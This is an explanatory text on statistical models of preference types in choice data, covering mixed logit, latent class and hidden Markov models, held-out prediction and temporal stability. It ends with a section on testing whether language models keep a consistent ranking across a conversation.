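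The fixed-taste model treats most within-person variation as noise and underestimates the value of a large car by 10%. Becker and colleagues also conclude that it counts variation across one person's choices as differences between people. This happened with electric cars, where the model overestimated differences between people by 13%, but it underestimated those differences for large cars.

The last row matters most for anyone looking for types, because a type is a combination of tastes. Tastes for domestic and dark cars did not vary within a person, yet the fixed-taste model greatly underestimated the connection between them. The two-level model did hardly any better, although it was correctly specified. Becker and colleagues leave the reason for further research.

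### Predicting new people and known people

Whether a more accurate model of tastes predicts choices better depends on whose choices they are. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, simulated people's choices, with two thirds of the variance in tastes between people and one third within each person. They fitted a fixed-taste model and a two-level model, then used each to predict the choices of 25 new people and one more choice by each of 25 people from the original sample. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. For example, if the true probabilities of two options are 70% and 30%, a prediction of 67% and 33% has an error of 3%.

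The table gives average errors over 30 repetitions for the scenario where tastes were only weakly correlated. Both models were estimated with the same kind of Bayesian sampling.

| Sample | New people, fixed-taste | New people, two-level | Known people, fixed-taste | Known people, two-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 8 choices each | 0.61% | 0.58% | 3.66% | 3.69% |
| 250 people, 16 choices each | 0.60% | 0.50% | 2.97% | 2.96% |
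| 1,000 people, 8 choices each | 0.46% | 0.33% | 3.52% | 3.52% |
| 1,000 people, 16 choices each | 0.43% | 0.27% | 2.90% | 2.89% |

The two-level model predicts new people better, especially with a large sample, but predicts known people about equally well. Errors are larger for known people because the model must estimate one person's own tastes, not just the average behaviour of a population. Krueger and colleagues explain that both models pull each person's estimates towards the population average, and that 16 choices are too few to overcome this. Doubling the number of choices reduced the error for known people by almost a fifth, far more than allowing for within-person variation did.

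Becker and colleagues found much the same when they predicted eight more choices by each person in their simulation. In the scenario where tastes varied equally within and between people, the fixed-taste model gave the chosen option an average probability of 61.5%, and the two-level model gave it 61.6%. Yet the likelihood of the original choices overwhelmingly favoured the two-level model. Predicting further choices by the same people is therefore a weak test of whether tastes change, even when the data contain plenty of evidence that they do. *Flexibility without foresight* (2025) reports that researchers have hardly investigated whether mixed logit and latent class models predict better than simpler ones.

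The estimation method can matter more than the model. Variational Bayes replaces the exact distribution of the estimates with a simpler one. In a conference version of their paper, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that it was about twice as fast as sampling, but its prediction error for new people was up to ten times as large. By 2020 they had changed the approximation, and the method was 4.6 to 15.1 times as fast as sampling, with about the same error. An analyst using the earlier version might have blamed the two-level model for the poor predictions.

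### A small number of types

The mixed logit describes a smooth spread of tastes, whereas a mixture of types requires a few distinct ones. A latent class model has K types with shares πₖ and tastes βₖ, and everyone keeps the same type throughout. For one person, the likelihood is

∑ₖ πₖ ∏ₜ Pₜ(βₖ).

This is the fixed-taste likelihood with a sum over types in place of the integral. If people drew a new type for every choice, the sum would move inside the product.

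Once the researcher has estimated the shares and tastes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. Suppose half of all commuters take the train 80% of the time and the other half take it 20% of the time. Someone who takes the train on three days out of four belongs to the train type with probability

0.8³ × 0.2 / (0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8) = 0.94.

For someone who takes the train on two days out of four, the probability is one half.

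#### Types that switch

A hidden Markov model also has K types, but people can change type from one choice to the next, and the chance of switching depends only on their current type. It is called hidden because the researcher sees the choices but not the types. Besides each type's tastes, the researcher has to estimate the share of each type at the start and a table of switching probabilities. The table has two free entries with two types and 20 with five.

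The computer keeps a running total for each type, so it does not need to go through every possible sequence of types, of which there are 65,536 even with only two types and 16 choices. For the commuters above, the totals after one train journey are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the train type and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the car type. If commuters then keep their type with probability 0.9 and switch otherwise, the totals become 0.37 and 0.13. To include a second train journey, the computer multiplies these by 0.8 and 0.2 and adds the results, which gives a probability of 0.322 for two train journeys. This probability would be 0.34 if nobody ever switched and 0.25 if everyone drew a new type each time. These are the two special cases of the model, as they were for the two-level mixed logit.

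With two equally common types and a 0.9 chance of staying, the correlation between a person's types on two successive choices (the persistence share L) is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Each further choice multiplies the correlation by 0.8, so for choices five apart it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. On average, a person keeps a type for ten choices in a row.

| Choices apart | Types, 0.9 chance of staying | Choices, 0.9 chance of staying | Choices, fixed types |
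|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Noise lowers the correlations between choices below those between types, but does not change how fast they decline. In the table, each additional step still multiplies the correlation by 0.8. The rate of decline therefore shows how often people switch, and the overall level then shows how noisy their choices are. Unlike a true-and-error model, a hidden Markov model can estimate switching within a session from the order of the choices, if there are at least three.

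A hidden Markov model can make permanent differences between people look like slow switching. If some commuters never switch types and others draw a new type every day, a model that gives everyone the same switching probabilities will produce an estimated rate somewhere between the two, which describes neither group. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with one that adds a class of people who never switch.

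### Choosing the number of types

Researchers must choose the number of types in a latent class or hidden Markov model before they can estimate it. They usually fit the model with one type, then two, then three, and so on. They run each version from many random starting points because the search for the best estimates may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

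#### Information criteria

Each additional type improves the fit, so researchers subtract a penalty for the extra parameters. The two most common criteria, both of which should be as low as possible, are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood) and BIC = k ln(N) − 2 ln(likelihood),

where k is the number of parameters and N the sample size. The simulations by Becker and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. They compared fixed tastes with two levels, not different numbers of types, but the arithmetic is the same. The two-level model had three more parameters, so AIC prefers it if the log-likelihood rises by more than 3, and BIC if it rises by more than 11.4, taking N as the 2,000 people.

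| Within-person variation in the data | Rise in log-likelihood | AIC prefers | BIC prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | fixed | fixed |
| Low | 4.8 | two-level | fixed |
| Medium | 55.3 | two-level | two-level |
| High | 324.9 | two-level | two-level |

BIC misses the low level of variation, although it was in the data. It is also unclear what N should be when people make repeated choices. Counting the 16,000 choices instead of the people would raise the BIC threshold to 14.5. When the criteria disagree, it is best to keep both candidates for the remaining checks.

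#### Certainty of assignment

The researcher should next check how accurately the model assigns people to types. In the commuter example with fixed types, assigning each person to their more probable type would be right for about 90% of people after four choices and more than 99% after sixteen. If assignments are uncertain, the types may still exist, but the researcher should not label individuals or compare groups as if the labels were known.

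A model can assign people to types with high certainty even when there are no distinct types, so that certainty is limited evidence that the types are real. Suppose tastes vary continuously and the researcher fits two types. One will lie above the average and the other below. With enough choices per person, the model will assign nearly everyone to one of them with high certainty, because even someone near the middle is slightly closer to one type than the other.

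#### Split halves

If the types are real, they should appear again in other data. Researchers can test this by randomly splitting the people into two halves and fitting the model to each. The numbering of types is arbitrary, so type 1 in one half may correspond to type 3 in the other. The researcher therefore has to try the possible pairings (six for three types) and keep the one that makes the predicted choices most similar. A type is doubtful if it has no close counterpart in the other half, or if its counterpart makes up a very different share of people.

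To find out whether types last, the researcher must divide each person's choices in half and check whether both halves assign that person to the same type. Dividing the people instead only shows that the same types recur in the population. Even if no commuter ever changed type, with four choices in each half the two labels would match only 81% of the time, and 50% would match by chance. It also helps to divide the choices in two ways, because if types drift, labels from odd- and even-numbered choices, which are close together in time, should match more often than labels from the first and last halves.

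#### Data with only one type

The most demanding check uses simulated people who all have the same utility function. The researcher fits a model with one type plus noise, simulates choices from it for the same number of people and the same menus as in the real data, and runs the entire procedure on the simulated choices. Repeating this several hundred times shows how often the procedure reports two or more types when there is only one, and how much a second type typically improves the fit.

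This simulation also replaces the usual significance test, which does not work for the number of types. If there is only one type, the second could have any tastes and a share of zero, or any share and the same tastes as the first. The standard theory does not apply because it requires the parameters to have definite values. If the improvement in the real data is larger than in 95% of the simulations, the researcher can reject the hypothesis of one utility with the kind of noise simulated. Other kinds of noise remain possible, so the researcher should simulate every plausible one.

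### When noise looks like a type

Suppose everyone has the same ranking, but half the people answer carefully and pick the better option 95% of the time, while the other half pick it only 65% of the time. A logit with a single taste and the same amount of noise for everyone cannot explain why some people are so much more consistent than others. A latent class model can fit this pattern with two types, one with a taste of 2.94 and the other with 0.62. The two types have the same ranking and differ only in how carefully they answer, but the estimates could be misread as showing that half the population cares nearly five times as much about the difference between the options.

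This happens because a logit can estimate tastes only relative to the amount of noise. If one type's weights are all about the same multiple of another's, the two types may differ only in how carefully people answer. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) shows that a mixed logit can accommodate such differences if it allows the weights on different features to be correlated. It also discusses scale-adjusted latent class models, which let people differ in noise separately from their tastes. Two types with proportional weights count as one when the question is whether people hold different rankings.

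Occasional lapses of attention can also create a spurious type. Suppose people with the same tastes would pick the better option 70% of the time in a hard choice and 99% of the time in an easy one, but answer at random in one case out of ten. The observed frequencies are then 68% and 94%. A logit that matches the hard choices predicts 98% for the easy ones, so it cannot fit both. A hidden Markov model fits both frequencies perfectly by adding a type with a 10% share that is indifferent between all options. The estimated switching probabilities would show that this type is spurious, since a person who has just lapsed is no more likely than anyone else to lapse on the next choice.

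Changes of type can also lead a model to include a type that does not exist. If commuters keep their type with probability 0.9 from one choice to the next, only 39% of them get through ten choices without switching. A latent class model, which does not allow switching, may put many of the others into a third class of people who take the train about half the time, even though no commuter is ever undecided between train and car. The model's estimates do not depend on the order of each person's choices, so they miss these people's long runs of train journeys and long runs of car journeys.

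Smooth variation in tastes is harder to detect because the model's assumptions about noise and the order of choices still hold. The selected number of types then tends to rise with sample size, since more data lets the model divide the same distribution more finely. Researchers can check for this by refitting the model to random subsamples of, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 people. If the number of types keeps growing and the existing types shift each time, a mixed logit probably describes the population better than any set of discrete types.

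## Predicting choices from new menus and on later occasions

A mixture with enough types will match almost any choices that a random utility model allows, so a good fit is weak evidence that the types are real. Predicting choices left out of the fit is a harder test. The researcher fits the types on some menus, uses a few of one person's choices to infer that person's probable type, and then predicts their choice from a held-out menu.

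The mixture's prediction should do better than two simpler predictions. The first gives everyone the population frequency, which can come from other people's choices on the held-out menu. This benchmark is then hard to beat because it uses information the mixture lacks. The second comes from a single utility function plus noise, fitted to the same menus as the types.

### What one choice is worth

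Suppose half of all hotel guests hold the ranking abcd and half hold badc, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A guest chooses a from {a, b}. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this guest holds abcd rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The probability that they will choose c from {c, d} is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The first term covers guests who hold abcd and answer correctly, and the second covers guests who hold badc and make a mistake. Both benchmarks predict 0.50 whatever the guest chose before, because half of all guests choose c and a single utility that fits this frequency must give c and d the same value.

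Log loss is a standard score for such predictions. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.50 always scores 0.69. A prediction of 0.82 scores 0.20 when it is right and 1.71 when it is wrong, which averages

0.82 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 1.71 = 0.47.

Further choices help less and less. The table assumes that each one comes from a pair on which the two types disagree.

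| Choices observed | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| One | 0.47 |
| Two | 0.41 |
| Three | 0.37 |
| Type known for certain | 0.33 |

Response errors keep the score from falling below 0.33.

The test can also distinguish between mixtures that fit the choice frequencies equally well. An analyst who had chosen the mixture of abdc and bacd would predict d with probability 0.82 after seeing a guest choose a. That analyst would score 1.44, much worse than someone who knew nothing about the guest.

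Log loss also penalises a model for overstating how long types last. If guests redraw their ranking for every choice, a prediction of 0.82 scores 0.96 on average. With a persistence share of 0.6, guests choose the same scenery twice 69% of the time. Predictions based on fixed types are then right 69% of the time, but their log loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 every time. A model that allowed for drift would predict the same choices with lower probabilities and score 0.62.

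The types may clearly beat both benchmarks for other reasons. If a and c both appear on the left of the screen, a guest who always clicks left will seem to prefer mountains, so the researcher should randomise the positions. A model in which tastes vary smoothly may also score as well as the types do, in which case people need not fall into distinct groups. The scores are also uncertain. Because one person's choices are related, the researcher should estimate this uncertainty by resampling people rather than single choices.

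### New pairs, larger menus and new options

The simplest held-out menu is a new pair of familiar options, because a ranking already determines the choice. The researcher should hold out pairs on which the types disagree. Guests with the ranking abcd and guests with the ranking badc all prefer a to c, for example, so a single utility predicts their choices from {a, c} just as well as the two types do.

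With a larger menu, the ranking still determines the best option, but the error rate from pairs doesn't determine which option people choose by mistake. A guest with the ranking abcd who errs when offered {a, b, c} could choose b or c. Logit noise makes b the more likely mistake, while a slip of the finger makes both equally likely. The researcher has to choose a rule for these mistakes before looking at the held-out data, because otherwise any poor prediction can be blamed on the errors.

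A ranking does not determine where a new option belongs. A fifth hotel could go in any of five places in the ranking abcd. To predict its place, the researcher needs a utility based on the hotels' attributes. Suppose a and b score 1 for comfort, c and d score 0, and the mountain hotels, a and c, get a bonus of 1. A guest who gives comfort a weight of 2 values the four hotels at 3, 2, 1 and 0, while a guest who gives it a weight of 4 values them at 5, 4, 1 and 0, so both hold the ranking abcd. If a new mountain hotel opens with a comfort score of 0.6, the first guest values it at 2.2 and prefers it to b, while the second values it at 3.4 and prefers b.

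Two people who made identical choices from every old menu can therefore differ on a new option. A failed prediction about a new option is also harder to interpret, because the guest's tastes may have changed or the formula may have left out something that matters to them, such as the new hotel's swimming pool.

### Why pairs may not determine choices from larger menus

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study this problem for the models of human preference that developers use to train language models. Developers usually collect comparisons between two answers and fit a logit that gives each answer one utility for all users. Such a model cannot learn about a person from their past choices, because each unseen option has the same average utility whatever that person chose before.

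Their alternative is a correlated probit, in which the utilities follow a joint normal distribution. If people who like one option a lot tend to like another, the two utilities have a positive correlation, and a choice involving one of them helps to predict a choice involving the other. For a pair, the model gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/σₓᵧ),

where μ is an option's average utility, σₓᵧ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the averages are equal, the result is 50% for every pair, whatever the correlations.

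The correlations still matter for larger menus. Suppose x and y are red buses from two companies and z is a blue bus, and the utilities of all three have the same average and spread.

| Utilities | Each pair | Choice from {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50/50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| x and y almost perfectly correlated, z independent | 50/50 | 25%, 25%, 50% |

In the second row, someone who likes one red bus also likes the other, so the two compete for the same passengers. A logit fitted to the pairs predicts the first row, so it overestimates the demand for red buses. The problem also arises when the averages are unequal. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any correlated probit with three or more options, infinitely many others produce the same frequencies on every pair.

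#### What a choice from three options adds

Asking people for their favourite of three options solves the problem for this model, because those choices, combined with choices from pairs, determine the shares of all six rankings.

Only differences between utilities affect choices, so two numbers describe a person's tastes over three options, and each person can be plotted as a point on a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of options, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Choices from pairs show the share of people on each side of each line, and combining these with choices from all three options gives the share in each slice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that only one normal distribution matches the shares in all six slices, once the researcher fixes the scale on which utility is measured. With more options, the researcher can analyse three at a time and use pairs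 that appear in more than one triple to put the results on a common scale.

The result depends heavily on the normal distribution. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates*, make no assumption about the form of the distribution. They find that predicting choices from every menu with a small constant error requires observing choices from menus of up to about √n options, where n is the total number of options. With 100 options, that means menus of ten, give or take a constant factor. Fitting such a general model is also computationally difficult. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023) reports an efficient approximate method for menus of any fixed size, whereas an earlier method worked only for pairs.

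Identification does not guarantee good estimates either. In the main theorem by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the number of answers that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is a lower limit on the share of people who hold each ranking of any three options. Halving γ therefore multiplies that number by more than 16 million. This is an upper bound, so far fewer answers may be enough in practice, but it shows how hard correlations are to estimate when almost everyone agrees about some options.

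#### Does it help with real choices?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their method on individuals. For each person, they took six items, gave the model that person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. The table gives the median percentage of correct predictions in some of their tests.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
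|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, correlations of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, different averages, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, set A | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

In the simulations, best-of-three data make a large difference when the options are equally popular on average. With real choices, the method clearly beats a probit fitted to pairs but hardly improves on a logit that ignores the person's earlier answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these data are much more popular than others, so a common utility predicts well. Percentages of correct predictions don't reflect how confident each prediction was, so log loss might show either a larger difference between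 the models or no difference.

The correlations look sensible. In the Netflix data, the utilities of *Spider-Man* and its sequel had a correlation of 0.56, and those of *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* had a correlation of −0.41. The correlations also changed which short menu was recommended. If a restaurant could serve only two kinds of sushi from set A, the logit would recommend fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The best-of-three probit would replace the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which many people who don't care for tuna like. More people in the test data would then find their favourite on the menu.

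Even a perfectly estimated correlation would be useless for predicting individuals who drew new tastes for every answer.

### When adding an option raises another's share

Some choices from larger menus rule out a mixture of rankings. Under such a mixture, anyone who picks a from {a, b, c} must rank a above b, so they would also pick a from {a, b}. The share choosing a therefore cannot rise when c is added to the menu, a condition called regularity.

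No mixture of rankings can produce an attraction effect. Suppose a is a good but expensive camera, b is a cheap one, and c is slightly worse than a but costs more. If 50% of people choose a from {a, b} and 60% choose it from {a, b, c}, then c has acted as a decoy that makes a look like a bargain. In a mixture of rankings, the only people who choose a from {a, b} but not from {a, b, c} are those who rank c first, a second and b third. Their share would have to be 50% minus 60%, or minus 10%, which is impossible.

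Adding more types cannot explain a violation of regularity, because regularity holds for each ranking and so for any average of them. Letting people draw a new ranking for every choice cannot explain it either, as long as they draw from the same distribution for every menu. Nor can noise in the utilities, since it only produces more rankings. An error rate that depends on the menu can produce the same frequencies, for example if everyone prefers a but 50% choose wrongly when c is absent and 40% when it is present. An analyst who defends the mixture this way must explain why people make fewer errors when they have an extra option.

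Despite a violation, the types may still predict a person's choices from one pair to another. But they cannot be complete rankings that people apply unchanged to larger menus, so the researcher needs a model in which the menu affects what people want or notice.

### When the menu depends on the chooser

An apparent attraction effect can also come from how people get their menus. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant (a), a pizzeria (b) and a new high-end sushi restaurant (c) that nobody orders from. Half of the users rank the restaurants abc and half rank them bac. The platform's algorithm shows the new restaurant mainly to people who have ordered sushi before. Sushi lovers see {a, b, c} 90% of the time and {a, b} otherwise, while pizza lovers see {a, b, c} 10% of the time and {a, b} otherwise.

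The table follows 100 users.

| Menu | Sushi lovers, who choose a | Pizza lovers, who choose b | Observed share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| {a, b, c} | 45 | 5 | 90% |

The share choosing a rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when c appears, although c does not affect anyone's choice. If the platform showed everyone the same menu, with or without c, the share would be 0.5. Wang proves that any choice data can be explained this way. The analyst can attribute each choice to someone who ranks the chosen option first, and suppose that the platform showed people only the menus on which they would choose as observed. So an attraction effect is evidence against a mixture of rankings only if the menus did not depend on preferences.

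Such menus can distort a held-out test in either direction. An analyst who fits the types on {a, b} and assumes that the users who saw it are typical will conclude that 10% of people love sushi, and will predict that at most 10% choose a from {a, b, c}. This prediction fails badly even though every user has kept the same ranking. But someone who knows only which menu a user saw can predict the user's order 90% of the time, so a model that scores well on these data may have learned how the algorithm works without learning anything about rankings.

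Random assignment of menus avoids the problem. When menus are not randomly assigned, Wang shows how to limit the possible answers by counting how often each menu appears as well as what people choose from it. In the example, the 50 users who chose a must prefer a to b, and the 50 who chose b must prefer b to a, so exactly half of the population would choose a from {a, b}. The 45 who chose a from {a, b, c} would choose a from that menu, but the 5 who chose a from {a, b} might prefer c. The share choosing a from {a, b, c} is therefore between 45% and 50%, which is no higher than the share from {a, b} and so rules out an attraction effect.

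The same figures show the algorithm's influence. Between 45 and 50 users would choose a from {a, b, c}, and 45 of them saw that menu. That is at least 90% of them, compared with 50% of all users. Exact answers are also possible if the platform uses the same rule in several cities whose tastes differ enough. Wang's proof assumes that the rule depends only on which option the user would choose from the menu, which would be false if the platform were testing different algorithms in different cities.

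Surveys that choose each question based on earlier answers create a similar dependence. Here the researcher knows the rule and can allow for it by comparing people who gave the same answers up to that point.

### Do types last for months and carry over to other tasks?

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, looked for lasting types in how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. In February 2010, 200 students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In May, 174 of them returned and faced the same choices again. The researchers dropped 14 who answered very inconsistently and analysed the remaining 160.

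Their utility function is a weighted average,

utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff,

where w depends on whether the chooser has more or less than the partner, and on whether the partner has just treated them kindly or unkindly. Someone with w = 0.25 would pay up to 33 cents to give the partner another dollar. A mixture with three types gave the clearest assignment of people to types. The amounts below come from the first session and apply when the partner has been neither kind nor unkind.

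| Type | Share | When ahead of the partner | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to give $1 | pays 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give $1 | pays 7 cents to give $1 |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | no significant effect | pays 78 cents to take away $1 |

The model assigned 121 of the 160 people (76%) to the same type in both sessions. We estimate from the rounded shares that about 42% would have matched by chance if people had drawn a new type in May. A persistence share of about 0.6 would produce the 76% match rate. As with the hotel guests, we cannot tell from two occasions whether everyone drifts between types or some people never change.

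The types' average tastes were also stable, apart from some change in how they responded to kindness. This is weaker evidence than the match rate, because Bruhin and colleagues took stability over time as one sign that they had chosen the number of types well. Models with two or four types gave unstable estimates.

#### Predicting behaviour in other games

In the May session, participants also played ten trust games. A partner could trust them with money, and they then decided whether to give the partner 900 points at a cost to themselves of 0 to 900 points. In two further games, they could pay to reward or punish a partner's earlier choice. Bruhin and colleagues used the types to predict each person's behaviour and measured how much of the variation the predictions explained.

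| Information used | Trust games | Reward and punishment games |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and background only | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| The same, plus predictions from three types | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| The same, plus each person's own estimated tastes | 37.4% | 30.2% |

A model with three types and 12 preference parameters in total predicted behaviour in these games almost as well as individual estimates, which used 640 parameters, four for each person. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that the individual estimates partly fit noise. The types therefore seem to capture most of the information in the original choices that helps predict this behaviour.

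It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing a person's type. Each person's personality and background are the same in all ten trust games, while the model's predictions also depend on how much it costs to be trustworthy. People are less generous when generosity costs more, which a model with one utility function for everyone would also predict. The reported comparison doesn't include such a model, so it cannot separate the effect of type from the effect of cost.

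The regressions also rescale the predictions before scoring them. In the trust games, a 10-percentage-point increase in the predicted probability went with an increase of only about 6 points in actual trustworthiness. The original predictions were too extreme, which log loss would have penalised.

Better evidence that the types carry over comes from the differences between them. Strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy and gave the largest rewards, as the model predicts, and the behindness-averse type punished the most. But some predictions failed:

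- The behindness-averse type should never have been trustworthy, except by mistake. In fact its members were about as trustworthy as the moderate altruists.
- Neither altruistic type should have punished anyone, yet both punished partners who had made an unkind choice.

Bruhin and colleagues think kindness and unkindness may have been more obvious in these games than in the original choices. The behindness-averse type was also the least stable. Only 56.5% of the people assigned to it in May had belonged to it in February, and its tastes were the least precisely estimated.

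The games took place in the same session as the choices used to predict behavior in them, so they tested whether types carry over to other tasks but not whether types last. A stricter test would have used each person's type in February to predict their behavior in the trust games in May. If that prediction had failed while the same-session predictions succeeded, the types would have been real but temporary.

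#### Attitudes to risk

In separate experiments on risky choice in Switzerland and China, researchers found the same two broad types of people. About 80% distort probabilities, and the rest weight outcomes almost in proportion to their probabilities. The mixture therefore recurs in different groups, but researchers need to follow individuals to find out whether they stay in the same type.

*Temporal stability of risk preference measures* reports a laboratory experiment that measured people's attitudes to risk in several ways on two occasions. The measures were remarkably stable for the group but unstable for individuals. This pattern would arise if each person's type were redrawn on each occasion from constant population shares. In *Temporal stability of cumulative prospect theory*, Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023) therefore use one model to ask separately whether the distribution of risk preferences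 in the population stays the same and how strongly individuals' preferences are correlated across occasions.

However, response errors can make test results differ between occasions even when preferences have not changed. To separate this noise from change, the researcher can give two versions of the test on the same day. For example, results might have a correlation of 0.5 on the same day and 0.4 three months apart. If the noise is independent and equally large each time, the underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 over three months, so they are much more stable than the uncorrected 0.4 suggests.

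## Testing whether a language model keeps one ranking through a conversation

Bruhin and colleagues retested their students after three months and could compare each student's type across the two sessions because the same person had answered both times. Separate calls to a language model have no such link, since calls with identical text are independent draws.

Pairing answers from separate calls gives the same result as when people redraw their type for every choice. About 25% of the pairs will contain both a and c, whichever of Fishburn's two hotel mixtures the model's choices resemble. Separate calls provide only choice frequencies, which can't distinguish between the two mixtures.

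### What separate calls can show

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. For most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility function for each model that gave each outcome its own average value and its own amount of independent noise. The function predicted choices better in larger models, and the probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest.

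A model can have a low cycle rate without having a lasting ranking. If its answers to three pairwise choices are independent and each agrees with the same order 99% of the time, they form a cycle only about 1% of the time. The result suggests that the largest models answer most of these questions the same way in every call, which leaves little variation for a mixture of rankings to explain.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) come closer to testing a mixture. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Each task had 50 items, and every model compared every pair in four wordings and both orders.

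Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one set of values plus noise could explain the choices. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and so does y against z. If the noise is equally large for every option, x should then beat z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. The data violated this condition in nearly all cases, even when wording and order were held constant. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the choices, but this does not follow if some options have more noise than others. For example, if x is slightly better than y, both have very little noise, and z has a lot, then x could beat y almost always, y could beat z 54% of the time, and x could beat z only 58% of the time. The utility model used by Mazeika and colleagues allows this pattern, so the test does not rule that model out.

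Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five components, each with its own values and rate of random answers. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of values, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of components ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so the highest estimates are the least reliable.

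Some components also look more like errors than preferences. Two of the components fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities, while the dominant component ranked it 41st.

The mixture draws a new component for every comparison, and the data contain no linked choices, so the results cannot show whether any component lasts. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their components lack independent validation. As of late 2026, no study appears to have fitted a mixture of rankings to several choices made within one conversation.

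### Where a language model could keep a type

Within a conversation, token sampling is the only source of randomness, so a randomly drawn type can persist only if the text reflects it.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for a hidden choice with no such trace. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard acknowledgement, they asked in separate branches whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model had picked a number and answered honestly, the probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the models they added up to 0.05 or less.

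A total near 1 doesn't prove there is a hidden number either. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

Contradictions are weaker evidence than these totals. In another game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to secretly choose an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. The model contradicted itself in 86.5% of trials. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct orderings. Most of the contradictions could therefore be response errors that would occur even if the model had a fixed object.

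Some models write out reasoning before they answer. A preference that appears in this reasoning can influence later choices if the system keeps the reasoning in the context, even if the user never sees it. If the system deletes the reasoning after each turn, only the visible answers can carry the preference forward. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) illustrates the problem with a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 claims to have thought of a word, accepts a guess, and then, when questioned, says it has no word stored.

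#### How answers can create a type

A model without a hidden type can still behave exactly like a person who has one. Suppose it first chooses a or b with equal probability. It then uses Bayes' rule to predict its next answer, as if its first had come from someone with the ranking abcd or badc and a 10% error rate. After choosing a, it will choose c with probability 0.82, as in the earlier prediction example. It will therefore choose a and then c with probability

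0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

A population in which half the people hold abcd, half hold badc, and everyone makes errors 10% of the time gives the same figure, ½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41. The two also match for longer sequences, so neither the panel tests described earlier nor a hidden Markov model can separate them.

If an experimenter secretly changes a person's recorded answer from a to b, the person's ranking stays the same, but a language model whose conversation is edited in the same way will go on as if it had chosen b. For a language model, keeping one ranking through a conversation means that the accumulated text continues to favour that ranking.

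### Three reasons for consistent answers

A model may have the same ranking in every context, with some noise in its choices. Its answers then agree because it is always more likely to choose the same options, and deleting or changing earlier answers does not affect later ones.

The context may instead determine which ranking the model uses. In that case, a choice of the mountain hotel raises the probability of every option that a mountain lover would rank highly, including options that have not yet come up in the conversation.

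The model may imitate its earlier answers. It may repeat the letter A or the word "yes", or choose an option because its description resembles that of the last one it chose. If the questions are similar enough, these answers can look as if they come from a ranking.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how strongly one answer affects another in 22 open-weight models, using 120 subjects. For each subject, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same subject. The two conversations were identical except for that token, so it must have caused any difference in the next answer.

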